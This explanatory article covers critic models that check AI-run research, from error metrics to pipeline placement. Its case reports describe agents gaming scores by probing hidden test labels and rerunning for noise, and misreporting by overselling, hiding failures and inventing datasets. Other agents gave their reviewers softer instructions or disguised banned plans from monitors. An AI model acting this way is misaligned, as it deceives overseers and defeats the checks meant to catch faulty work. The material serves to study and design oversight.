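# Critic models that check AI-generated research: what they must detect, and the balance between missed errors and false alarms

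## What a critic model is and how its mistakes are counted

A critic model, or critic, is an AI system that examines a piece of research and reports its faults. Much of the interest in critics comes from the spread of research agents, which are AI systems, usually large language models with access to a computer, that search the literature, write and run code and draft papers. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, gave an off-the-shelf coding agent only a broad area to work in and reported that five consecutive runs each produced a finished paper, with no research input from a human along the way. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, note that AI systems can produce candidate results faster than experts can review them. A critic can take over part of that review, but it can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss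 a real fault (a false negative, or missed error), and it can report a fault that is not there (a false positive, or false alarm).

### An automated project from question to conclusion

Suppose that a laboratory has a new training method that might make a language model more honest. The method continues the model's training on examples in which an assistant admits what it does not know. The laboratory hands the investigation, call it the honesty project, to a research agent. The agent's work forms a pipeline, a chain of steps from the research question to the reported conclusion:

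1. Question: the agent settles on something testable, namely whether the method raises the share of honest answers on a set of test questions.
2. Literature: it reads earlier work on honesty training and on ways to measure honesty.
3. Experimental design: it plans to train one copy of the model with the method, leave a second copy alone, and put the same 500 questions to both.
4. Code: it writes a training script, and a scoring script that labels each answer honest or dishonest.
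5. Runs: it trains the model and collects the answers.
6. Analysis: it finds 62% honest answers from the untouched copy and 74% from the trained one.
7. Write-up: it drafts a paper whose abstract claims that the method makes the model more honest.
8. Combination: the paper joins many other results, from which a person or another agent concludes whether the next model is safe to release.

Real projects come close to this. In a 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied agents that propose training methods and data to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Builders choose how finely a pipeline divides the work. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a 23-stage system that replaced a 12-stage version, which had packed too much into single steps and let poor intermediate results compound.

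Each step uses the previous step's output, so an early error can end up in a paper that looks coherent precisely because every section repeats it, as Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) stress in *ScientistOne*. Suppose the scoring script in the honesty project counts every "I don't know" as an honest answer. The trained copy now gives that reply often, even to questions it can answer, and this accounts for the whole rise from 62% to 74%. The conclusion is wrong even though the results table matches the logs and the abstract matches the table.

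Errors can also arise when results are combined. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that an overall safety assessment can mislead even when each result in it is correct within its stated uncertainty, because the results share assumptions and methods and so may be wrong together. For example, ten papers on honesty that all rely on one scoring script provide much less evidence than ten independent papers would.

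### What a critic returns, and what other checks return

An early and clear example of a critic is CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to critique computer code, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). It takes in a question and an answer and writes a critique made up of comments, each attached to a passage quoted from the answer. Each such comment is a flag, meaning a single reported fault and its location in the work. A good flag on the honesty project would quote the line of the scoring script that labels "I don't know" as honest and explain why the gain may be spurious.

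A reward model returns only a number. McAleese and colleagues also trained one to predict how people would rank critiques, then used its scores to train CriticGPT and to choose among its drafts. Scores work for training, but if the agent received only a score of 0.6 for the honesty paper, it would not know what to repair. Some systems fall between a reward model and a critic. The Automated Reviewer in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) writes full reviews, but its developers validated it on how well its verdicts match the decisions of human conference reviewers. Agreement on which papers to accept is weak evidence that a system finds the faults in them.

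A mechanical test applies a fixed rule, such as whether the code runs or whether the number in the paper matches the log. Such tests suit steps that produce something executable, and *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, finds the most credible mechanically graded results in coding and execution. But a mechanical test only covers what its author thought to check. Re-running the faulty scoring script would reproduce the 74% exactly, and the honesty paper would pass. Meng and colleagues' system therefore uses a deterministic step to confirm that reported scores and cited files exist and match, then a critic to look for what fixed rules cannot catch, such as overclaims, missing comparisons and unfair baselines. A critic can also run mechanical tests itself. Skepthical, a critic that Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues built and tested in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026),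 runs computer algebra and Python code to check some of the possible errors it finds before it reports them.

Human reviewers produce much the same kind of output as a critic model, but more slowly and with a different mix of mistakes. The contractors McAleese and colleagues hired spent a median of about fifty minutes on each piece of code. They caught fewer of the planted bugs than the models did, but also reported fewer bugs that did not exist.

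The effect of a flag depends on whether the critic is an adviser or a gate. In Fujimura's system, the critic is an adviser. It comments once on the research agent's five best candidate questions, and the agent decides which points to adopt. A critic is a gate if its verdict can stop work from moving to the next step. *AutoResearch* (2026) describes a gate that returns pass, partial or fail, and anything short of a pass sends the work back for diagnosis, revision or a new run. An agent can ignore a false alarm from an adviser, but the same false alarm at a gate holds up sound work.

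### Four outcomes and five rates

Suppose the laboratory runs 100 projects like the honesty project, and someone later establishes for certain that 20 were faulty and 80 were sound. To keep the counting simple, suppose also that each faulty project contains one fault and that the critic raises at most one flag per project. If it flags a faulty project, the flag names the real fault.

| | Critic flags it | Critic passes it | Total |
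|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty work | 16 (errors caught) | 4 (missed errors) | 20 |
| Sound work | 8 (false alarms) | 72 (rightly passed) | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Five rates follow from these counts.

| Rate | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of work that is faulty before any check | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Detection rate, or recall | Share of real errors that the critic reports | 16 / 20 | 80% |
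| Precision | Share of the critic's flags that are correct | 16 / 24 | 67% |
| False-flag share | Share of the critic's flags that are wrong | 8 / 24 | 33% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of sound work that the critic wrongly rejects | 8 / 80 | 10% |

The false-flag share and the false-alarm rate count the same eight mistakes. They differ in what the eight are divided by. Someone who reads the critic's flags finds one in three to be wrong, while the agents that did sound work see one project in ten held up. To get from one figure to the other takes both the detection rate and the base rate. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate,

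false-flag share = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + db].

With d at 80% and f at 10% as before, the same critic would have a false-flag share of about 70% if only 5% of projects were faulty, and 11% if half were. Precision and the false-flag share therefore depend on how much of the work is faulty as well as on the critic, and both look better on a test set full of planted errors than they would on mostly sound work.

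A high detection rate means little on its own, because a critic that flags everything will catch every error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and counted how many each system caught, but states that he did not measure false positives. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI reviewers rejected both of the agent-written papers. Both deserved rejection, so the result does not show whether the reviewers have good judgement or reject everything they receive. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires testing the critic on work known to be sound.

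A pass also does not certify that a project is sound. Four of the 76 passed projects are faulty, and nothing distinguishes them from the other 72. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a verifier for economic theory, makes the general point that a verifier that fails to break a claim has only failed to refute it on the attempts made.

Unlike the 100 projects, a real paper may contain several faults and draw several flags. A critic might wrongly object that 500 test questions are too few for the honesty project and miss the fault in its scoring script. Counting by paper would make this a success, because the critic flagged faulty work, while counting by fault would record one missed error and one false alarm.

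### One name for several quantities

Published work uses "false-positive rate" for both the false-flag share and the false-alarm rate. Zubeldia and colleagues ran reviewers on copies of real papers with planted errors and on clean copies without them. Their false-positive rate is the share of flags on the clean copies that were clearly false according to a panel of checks. A flag on a clean copy can be correct because the original paper may contain errors. Skepthical raised 106 flags on 15 clean astrophysics papers, and its rate was 2.8%, or three false flags. If those three were in different papers, one paper in five drew a false flag.

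By contrast, *RPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice false premises in requests for recommendations, divides by clean inputs. Models made unwarranted criticisms in 24 of 4,400 responses to clean requests, a false-positive (false-alarm) rate of 0.55%. The task is quite unlike research, but even if the tasks were identical, the different denominators would make it a mistake to compare this rate with Skepthical's 2.8% and conclude that one system is five times as accurate.

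The meaning of "positive" also varies. If it means that a checker found a fault, a false positive is a false alarm. But researchers who train models on a checker's verdicts tend to use "positive" to mean that the work is correct, so a false positive is a missed error. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, use "false positive" for an incorrect response that earns a reward. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes a system that attempts open mathematical problems, uses the term for a wrong proof that the critic accepted. Nie and colleagues call the share of valid solutions that a verifier rejects the "false negative rate". For the 100 projects, Gupta and Joshi's false-positive rate would be 20% (4 of the 20 flawed projects), and Nie and colleagues' false-negative rate would be 10% (8 of the 80 sound ones).

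Other papers count mistakes differently. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports a false-negative rate of 7.9% for a set of critics in commercial use, meaning that an error reached the user in 41 of 522 sessions. Dividing by all projects in the same way gives a rate of 4% for the 100 projects, although the critic missed 20% of the faults. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) counts any AI comment that matches no concern of the human reviewers as a false alarm, even if the comment identifies a real fault that they all overlooked.

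### Faults of different weight

All of these rates count every fault equally. Suppose two critics each catch 16 of the 20 faults. One misses four misspelt figure captions, while the other misses four papers in which the agent swapped the labels of the trained and untrained models, so the abstract claims the method made the model more honest when it made it less honest. Both critics have a detection rate of 80%, but the second would be unsuitable for a safety assessment.

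Zubeldia and colleagues plant errors at three levels and report detection separately for each. A subtle error may be a typo, or a second decimal that differs between the abstract and the body. A clear error may be a mismatch between methods and results. Blatant errors include a cited conclusion that has been reversed and an abstract that contradicts the paper. Nie and colleagues instead sort the critic's flags into substantial errors, minor errors and errors that are not real, and only a substantial error leads to rejection. They add that the line between minor and substantial depends on the task, since a slip that is harmless in a proof sketch could cause a severe accident in production.

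A nitpick, or true but trivial flag, is hard to classify because it counts as correct, which raises precision, but still takes up the reader's time. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that when users of a public reviewing tool voted comments down, most of their complaints concerned false positives and minor nitpicks. Verdicts on whole works can also be hard to classify. The critic in *ProofCouncil* rejected at every stage a solution that human referees judged correct up to minor revisions. Whether that was a false alarm depends on whether a proof that needs minor revisions counts as faulty.

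The base rate of faulty papers also depends on which mistakes count. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that examined 2,500 published AI papers and flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 of them, or 99.2%. It flagged potentially substantive mistakes in far fewer, from 23.8% of papers at one venue to 36.0% at another. These figures come from the checker's own flags, so they include any false alarms it raised. Still, if any mistake made a paper faulty, only 19 of the 2,500 would be left as sound papers for measuring a false-alarm rate.

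## Case reports: the faults found in AI-run research

The faulty scoring script in the honesty project is a made-up example, but agents have made similar mistakes in real projects. Several teams have examined the code, logs and drafts that agents produced to find out what went wrong, and their reports give a first idea of what a critic has to detect.

### Work that differs from its description

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper with as little human help as possible. Six agents, working in sequence, generated an idea from two published papers, turned it into testable hypotheses, planned the experiments, evaluated the output, decided on revisions and outlined the paper. A separate coding agent, Claude Code, wrote and ran the experiments and drafted the text. Three of the four attempts failed during implementation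 or evaluation. The fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

One of the failed attempts aimed to jointly train a planner that searches a tree of possible actions and a model that predicts their uncertain outcomes. The training script completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour and kept hitting time limits. Claude Code then replaced the tree search with actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method that needs much less compute (and is unrelated to critic models), but the method's name still referred to the tree search.

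Another attempt was meant to compare a new training objective with Dreamer, an established reinforcement learning system. Claude Code rewrote Dreamer from scratch and fed it zeros in place of the real rewards, so part of the system had nothing to learn from. Another line of code prevented the new objective from training the model it was supposed to train. The rewritten Dreamer performed 95% below published benchmarks, so any gain over it would be meaningless, even if every number in the paper matched the logs.

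From the four attempts, Trehan and Chopra name six recurring failure modes:

- Bias toward training data: agents fell back on popular libraries and data formats, even when their instructions said otherwise.
- Implementation drift: they moved to simpler methods when the planned one ran slowly or broke.
- Memory and context problems: they lost track of earlier decisions and settings as a project grew.
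- Overexcitement: they declared success despite obvious failures and inflated the importance of the results.
- Lack of domain intelligence: they lacked the practical knowledge that published papers leave out, such as which baseline suits a task.
- Lack of scientific taste: they did not recognise badly designed experiments.

These mostly explain why an agent goes wrong, and one cause can produce different faults. Bias toward training data made Claude Code install an outdated library, which failed visibly. In the successful attempt, the same bias made it ignore a dataset field that held the context for each prompt, and code can run without errors despite that mistake. A critic has to recognise the fault in the work, whatever caused it.

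### Good scores for the wrong reason

An agent can also describe its method accurately and still get its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the project. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had been trained on the correct labels. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, whereas two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods.

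The researchers had removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces. Agents sent their predictions to a remote server, which returned only a score. They found several ways around this:

- On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right, which made the weak teacher unnecessary.
- On coding problems, where the task was to judge whether a program was correct, they ran the programs against tests and read off the answer.
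- They trained with many random seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next one.
- They recovered hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. They did this for the five examples they were least sure of.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones when the researchers patched the environment. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, states that the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries.

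Some of these tricks would be hard for a critic to recognise as faults, because nothing in the code is wrong. Running a program against tests, for example, is a sensible way to find out whether it works. It was a fault here only because the project was about learning from a weak teacher, so a critic would have to know the project's research question to catch it. Extra test data does not always expose such faults either. On mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on the harder problems that Wen and colleagues had set aside to test generalisation.

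The headline result should be read with some caution for the same reason. It comes from a third dataset, of chat preferences, which the researchers chose because it was harder to game, but the agents could still query its test set without limit. The best method transferred to mathematics (0.94) and less well to coding (0.47). When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement, although this was a limited first trial.

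Gaming also occurred in automated alignment runs in which four to six Claude agents competed on a leaderboard, usually for about 16 hours and a couple of hundred submissions. The researchers analysed the logs and, partway through, questioned copies of the agents about what they were doing. The person in charge of one run had thought it went well, but the questioning showed that one agent had killed its own run to copy a competitor and another had started to optimise the held-out score directly. A third had decided the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row, hoping for a lucky result.

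In another run, an AI judge scored a blog post that the agents were supposed to improve with new evidence. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents kept resubmitting it until noise in the judge's scores produced a new high. The researchers got their best results from a task whose metric was useless because agents reached the top score immediately. The agents therefore devised harder tests of their own and worked on those.

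People judging these runs both missed faults and dismissed real work. When the team repeated the blog-post task, the researcher dismissed the whole run, but questioning the agent turned up some real work. An agent can lie when questioned, so these findings are not certain either.

### Weak designs and conclusions that go too far

The most detailed reviews of complete papers come from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were given the central question of an unpublished paper, along with six days and $3,000 in model credits. They did all the engineering themselves, including debugging rented GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6.

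The first question was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled as directions in its weights. The reviewer, David Africa, objected that the agent had apparently hand-picked its five traits, and that the results did not hold when it expanded the set to ten. The agent's main measure was also close to circular. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, such as formality, then counted how many words typical of that trait the model produced, so a high count might show only that the model had copied the vocabulary. The paper also lacked a control in which the same model was trained on general instructions.

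The second question called for a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tabular data loses accuracy because the data have changed. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Nguyen also asked why the agent had written its own version of a competing method when the original code was public. The agent recommended a different detector, which scored 0.76 on artificially altered data and 0.60 on real changes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Nguyen could not tell which detector had produced one of the results tables, because the main text and an appendix described two different procedures.

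Neither paper appears to have been dishonest. The research team read the code and the model calls and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the lead agent had been instructed to double-check their work and caught all five. Nguyen praised the paper's candour about its limitations. Both papers clearly deserved rejection, but a critic that looked only for deception would have found little to object to in them.

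Trehan and Chopra's tree-search attempt also had a weak design. It compared the new method with the baseline using a single random seed. The test was a small grid world, easy enough that both methods avoided almost every accident, so the experiment could not have shown an advantage even if there was one.

Their remaining failed attempt began when the idea-generating agent misread a published paper. The paper had proposed future work on how AI agents might identify or design ways to communicate, and the agent took this to include communication with entirely new partners. Its authors replied that they had meant something narrower, based on public observations or tasks. Checking that the cited paper exists would not have caught this, since the paper is real and contains the passage.

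### Failures that agents do not mention

In Redwood Research's April 2026 post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes his work with AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In his experience, they oversell their work, play down or omit problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published paper and test some further ideas, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. Another agent ran a script to set up new computers and reported that the task was done, despite receiving errors that showed the script had failed. Agents usually admitted such failures as soon as he asked about them directly.

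One of his examples is a data leak. He had agents write a set of questions that each required several steps of reasoning, but in the first version the questions themselves gave away the answer to an intermediate step. When he asked to see some of the data, the agent showed him a neatly formatted sample and did not mention the problem. It identified the leak immediately once he asked whether there were any issues.

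This is one researcher's experience, and Greenblatt says his use is unusual because he often gives agents very difficult tasks with results that are hard to check, and lets them run for a long time without supervision. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells less. He thought it about 70% likely that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

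His account does fit the one attempt that worked for Trehan and Chopra. Some of its outputs were degenerate and some results lacked statistical significance, but the first drafts stressed the positive findings. Humans had to intervene to get the problems reported properly. The two papers that Africa and Nguyen reviewed are evidence against his account, since those agents reported their negative results and listed their limitations at length.

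Developers measure a related behaviour, cheating, by giving models tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. According to the Redwood Research post, Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, cheated on about 20% of these tasks even though its instructions clearly told it not to. Earlier models had similar rates. The figure does not measure how often a model falsely claims to have finished a task, since a model could cheat and say so, or make a false claim without having cheated on any test. It also does not show how often a model would cheat on research tasks that it can do.

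### What AI reviewers caught and missed

Some of these projects already had a rudimentary critic. Trehan and Chopra's evaluation agent detected that the tree search was missing and rejected the comparison with the broken Dreamer baseline. It did not flag the degenerate outputs in the attempt that became a paper. Trehan and Chopra attribute over-optimistic evaluations to the evaluator relying on the coding agent's reports when it should have examined the raw logs.

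Greenblatt finds that a separate AI reviewer helps, and that it gives a reasonable picture in fairly simple cases. He lists four recurring problems:

1. Agents that launch their own reviewers sometimes give them instructions that lead to a much less critical review.
2. Agents' write-ups sometimes convince reviewers that the work succeeded when it did not. Occasionally this happens even when the reviewer has instructions to look for the exact kind of cheating that took place.
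3. A reviewer's rating can be a poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that cheat achieve less but look better.
4. Reviewers miss cheating much more often if nobody tells them to look for it and what kind to expect.

The first two suggest that a critic should not depend on the agent it is checking for either its instructions or its evidence.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, most of the trouble came from how the agents responded to review. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the points that the human experts raised later. For example, it objected that a null result on six hand-designed statistics could not establish that no advantage existed, which was essentially Nguyen's complaint. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They added caveats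 and narrowed their claims when they should have redesigned the experiments.

The verdicts were also too mild, mostly "Weak Reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its recommendations too much weight. So a critic can find the right fault and still fail to improve the work if it does not make clear which faults matter most.

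### Eight kinds of fault

The table sorts the faults by what is wrong with the work. An omission here is a fault where something is missing from the paper.

| Kind of fault | Documented case | Omission? |
|---|---|---|
| Result not produced as described | The main text and an appendix gave different procedures for the same results table (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*) | No |
| Code that departs from the stated method | The coding agent replaced a tree search with a simpler method (Trehan and Chopra) | If the paper does not mention the change |
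| Faulty baseline or data leak | The baseline received zeros in place of rewards (Trehan and Chopra) | No |
| Gamed metric | Agents worked out hidden test labels from changes in their score (Wen and colleagues) | If the paper gives only the score |
| Conclusion stronger than the evidence | A few signals failed, and the agent concluded that none could work (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*) | No |
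| Failure left out | An agent reported success after its setup script had failed (Redwood Research) | Yes |
| Misused citation | An agent read a proposal for future work too broadly (Trehan and Chopra) | No |
| Weak design | One random seed, and a task too easy to separate the methods (Trehan and Chopra) | Often, as with a missing control |

Omissions are hard for a critic to flag because a flag has to point to a place in the work, and a missing experiment has no sentence to quote. Suppose the agent in the honesty project trained the model with eight random seeds and reported only the best one. The abstract and the results table could both be accurate. A critic that saw only the paper would have to notice that the number of seeds was missing. If the critic also had the logs, it could find the other seven runs.

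A critic can check for faults other than omissions by comparing a claim with its source. It can compare a conclusion with the results, or a description of a cited paper with the paper itself, provided that it has both.

### What the cases cannot show

None of these reports shows how common each fault is. Trehan and Chopra pursued only four ideas and say they cannot judge how common the failure modes they found are. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* draws on two research questions and five runs, including two pilots and a repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol in which most of the same failures occurred. Greenblatt has seen Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on certain kinds of task, but he is unsure how widely that applies.

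These case reports do not give a usable base rate of faults per project, because most of the teams chose difficult or open-ended problems and several pushed the agents close to their limits. The reports also include little information about how often human researchers would have made the same mistakes on the same problems.

The people who searched for faults may have been biased by their own expectations. In a post on the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, two members of the team that ran the study with Africa and Nguyen say that the team spent over a hundred hours analysing logs. Some of its core members have publicly argued that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely to come soon, and the team acknowledges that it may have noticed failures more readily when they fitted its views. Africa and Nguyen knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the same question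 in a different way. The scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, so a modest bias would probably not have changed the verdicts, but it could have affected which faults Africa and Nguyen emphasised.

Case reports are also limited to the faults that somebody noticed. If the agent, its AI reviewers and the human readers all overlooked an error, perhaps because it was a kind that every checker tends to miss, it does not appear in any of these accounts. For the same reason, a detection rate cannot be calculated from these reports. Trehan and Chopra's evaluation agent caught two broken experiments, but nobody knows how many faults it missed.

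## Where critics can be placed, what they need to see and what they should return

Some of the faults in the case reports were visible before any experiment ran. In the comparison with Dreamer, Trehan and Chopra's agents planned to train on a fixed dataset, but Dreamer has to learn from data it collects as it goes. A critic with knowledge of Dreamer could have flagged the problem in the plan. Other faults, such as a run the paper leaves out, show up only when someone compares the draft with the logs. A laboratory therefore has to decide where in the pipeline to put its critics and what to let them read.

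### What a critic can do at each step

The table covers the eight steps of the honesty project. Each critic also needs the output of the earlier steps, because checking whether code follows a plan requires access to the plan.

| Step | What the critic can judge | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Whether the answer is already known or follows from the definitions | Candidate questions, closest earlier work, purpose of the project | Objections to each candidate |
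| Literature | Whether cited papers exist and support what the agent takes from them | Full text of the cited papers, the agent's notes | Each borrowed claim next to the passage it rests on |
| Experimental design | Baselines, controls, sample size, choice of metric, cost | Plan and budget | Missing comparisons, and results that would count against the hypothesis |
| Code | Whether the code does what the plan describes, and whether test data leak into training | Code, plan, sample of the data | Flags on particular lines, results of tests |
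| Runs | Whether every planned run took place, finished and counted | Raw logs and outputs of all runs, including failed ones | A list that matches planned runs to actual ones |
| Analysis | Whether the numbers follow from the outputs, and whether something else could explain them | Raw outputs, analysis code, all runs | Recomputed numbers, rival explanations |
| Write-up | Whether each claim fits the results, and what the draft omits | Draft, plus all of the above | Flags on particular claims |
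| Combination | Whether several results depend on the same data, code or assumptions | All the papers with their code and data, and the projects that failed | Groups of results that could be wrong together |

A critic at the write-up step could look for almost any fault from the first seven rows if the records are complete. But by then the laboratory has paid for the runs, and anything nobody recorded is lost, such as candidate questions the agent dropped. Faults that several projects share become visible only at the last step.

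Now suppose the honesty project has one fault at each step.

| Step | Fault | How a critic at this step could catch it | Could a critic catch it from the paper alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | The agent asks whether training a model to admit ignorance makes it admit ignorance more often | Compare the question with what the laboratory wants to know | Yes |
| Literature | The agent cites a paper as proof that its 500 questions measure honesty, but the paper only shows that they measure knowledge | Read the cited paper | Only if it looks up the cited paper |
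| Experimental design | No copy of the model gets the same amount of training on unrelated examples | Read the plan | Yes |
| Code | The scoring script labels every "I don't know" as honest | Read the script next to a sample of answers | No |
| Runs | The agent trains with eight random seeds and keeps the best | Count the runs in the logs | No |
| Analysis | The agent drops blank answers from the trained copy's total but not from the other copy's | Recompute both percentages from the raw answers | Only if the paper gives both totals |
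| Write-up | The abstract claims greater honesty in general, but the test covers only factual questions | Compare the abstract with the test | Yes |
| Combination | Ten papers on honesty use the same faulty scoring script | Compare the code of all ten | No, and neither could a critic with all the records of one project |

### What the finished paper hides

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much access to logs and code helps an AI auditor. They studied two open-source systems that take a project from idea to paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The auditor judged whether projects contained methodological faults, such as choosing which result to report by its score on the test data. With only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as a coin toss. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time.

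In one experiment, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in a dataset, so no honest method should have scored much above 80% or 70% on the test. Four of The AI Scientist v2's twenty runs reported 97% or more. In these runs the system had cut down the dataset or made up a new one, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory also made up a dataset in one run, and the reason recorded in its logs was to save time. Both systems used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do this less often. But if a paper does not mention the switch, it is just as hard to detect from the paper alone, whichever model wrote it.

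In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three coding agents write 117 computer-science papers. Reviewers with access to the code and logs scored the papers 0.42 to 0.86 points lower, on a ten-point scale, than a reviewer that saw only the manuscripts. The two kinds of review also used different systems and instructions, so access may not explain the whole difference. The researchers then checked the papers by hand and found that numbers or settings disagreed with the files in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's.

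How much the records help a critic depends on the research agent. Codex rarely misreported anything, but 41% of its papers had too little evidence, often a single dataset or random seed. Codex described many of these papers as pilot studies in the text, which a critic can read without the records.

A critic also needs to see which run each number is supposed to describe, because finding the number somewhere in the logs is not enough. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examined papers by nine research agents, found that most unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run.

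The logs should come from something other than the research agent. In three of Fujimura's five runs, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. Fujimura took all timings from a second set of records, kept by a separate management agent. Reviewers should not be able to alter the evidence either, so Zhang and colleagues gave theirs read-only access.

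All of these measurements come from finished projects. They show that a late critic does better with more records, but they give little evidence of how well a critic would do with only a plan.

### Early or late

Agents often make important choices early and never return to them. Luo and colleagues found that Agent Laboratory picked its test datasets straight after preparing the data and then kept them. In 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list. A critic that read the plan could have flagged this before the experiments ran, when fixing it would not have meant running them again.

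Fujimura's system has both an early critic and a late reviewer, so it gives some idea of what each can contribute. The early critic commented before the main plan existed and cost about $2 per run. It never changed which question the agent chose, but in every run it changed what the agent compared or measured. In one study, the agent investigated whether numerical summaries of satellite images help to match wetlands with similar water conditions. After the critique, it tested whether the summaries added anything to a strong baseline built from public terrain and water data.

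The late reviewer came from a different model family and could re-run each study from its records. In the wetland study, it found that scrambled summaries changed the result as much as the real ones did. The agent had written a rule for this situation before it saw any results but ignored it in the abstract, which a critic reviewing the plan could not have found.

But the late reviewer also found faults that had been there from the start. In two of the five studies, much of the answer was predictable from the design. In another, the early critic had objected to using one map for both calibration and validation because the map's errors would affect both. The agent switched to farmers' declarations of what they grew, and the late reviewer found that the declarations now served as both the truth and the labels for checking it. The agents had two hours to respond to the review, which was enough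 to rewrite an abstract or add a missing analysis, but not to start again. Fujimura did not compare the papers before and after either check, so nobody knows how much each check improved them.

Some faults only appear over a whole series of runs. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used checks at the start and end of a pipeline. In one of their tasks, which resembles the honesty project, Claude agents looked for ways to train a small model not to say things it knows to be false. Before training, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper without results, and it could not change the paper later. One monitor checked the code for banned data, and another compared the code with the description. After the runs, a third monitor read everything the agents had done, including their reasoning.

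That last monitor led to 39 confirmed cases of cheating among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, an agent had re-run the same model to try to get a higher score through noise. A code monitor would not flag a re-run, because the method is acceptable on its own. The problem is the repetition, which is visible only in the record of all the runs. The number of cases the monitor missed is unknown.

Early and late critics therefore do different jobs, and a pipeline should use both if resources allow. The second check removes fewer errors if the two critics tend to miss the same ones.

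### Gates and advisers in existing systems

The two monitors that Chen and colleagues used before training are gates, because the evaluator will not score code that they have not approved, and any edit cancels the approval. A gate like this gives the agent a reason to try to talk the reviewer into approving its work. In eight of the 39 cases, the agent tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. None of those methods reached the top three on its leaderboard. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes one way to weaken this incentive, which is to tell agents that they will lose nothing by declaring a failure.

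Gates can also distort results. *OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which each stage's output must pass a check written in code before the stage can finish. The checks cover novelty, data leakage, sample size and whether each reported number is traceable, among other things. When an experiment finds no effect, the pipeline sends the agent back to look for a new idea. That saves effort, but if the agent tries ten ideas and writes up the one that worked, the reader needs to know about the other nine. The system checks for multiple comparisons, and any critic of the final paper would need to see the abandoned attempts to make the same check. The pipeline in *FARS* (2026) keeps failed attempts in a shared workspace where a critic could inspect them.

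The problem is worse when the component that judges the work also picks what to report. The AI Scientist v2 has an internal evaluator that chooses the most promising of several experiments. Luo and colleagues gave it sets of five experiments and reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The evaluator chose that experiment 49% of the time, but never when the scores were in their original order. Hiding the test scores from the evaluator would remove this bias.

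Other systems let people stop the work. Luo and colleagues describe two commercial research assistants, Carl and Zochi, in which human experts must approve the work before experiments begin, before the write-up and at the end. *Agon* (2026) has an independent critic raise objections and leaves the decision to a human. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes three gates, ordered from fastest to slowest. The first checks in minutes whether the work is coherent, the second takes hours or days to reproduce the results, and in the third, human reviewers spend days or weeks on what is left.

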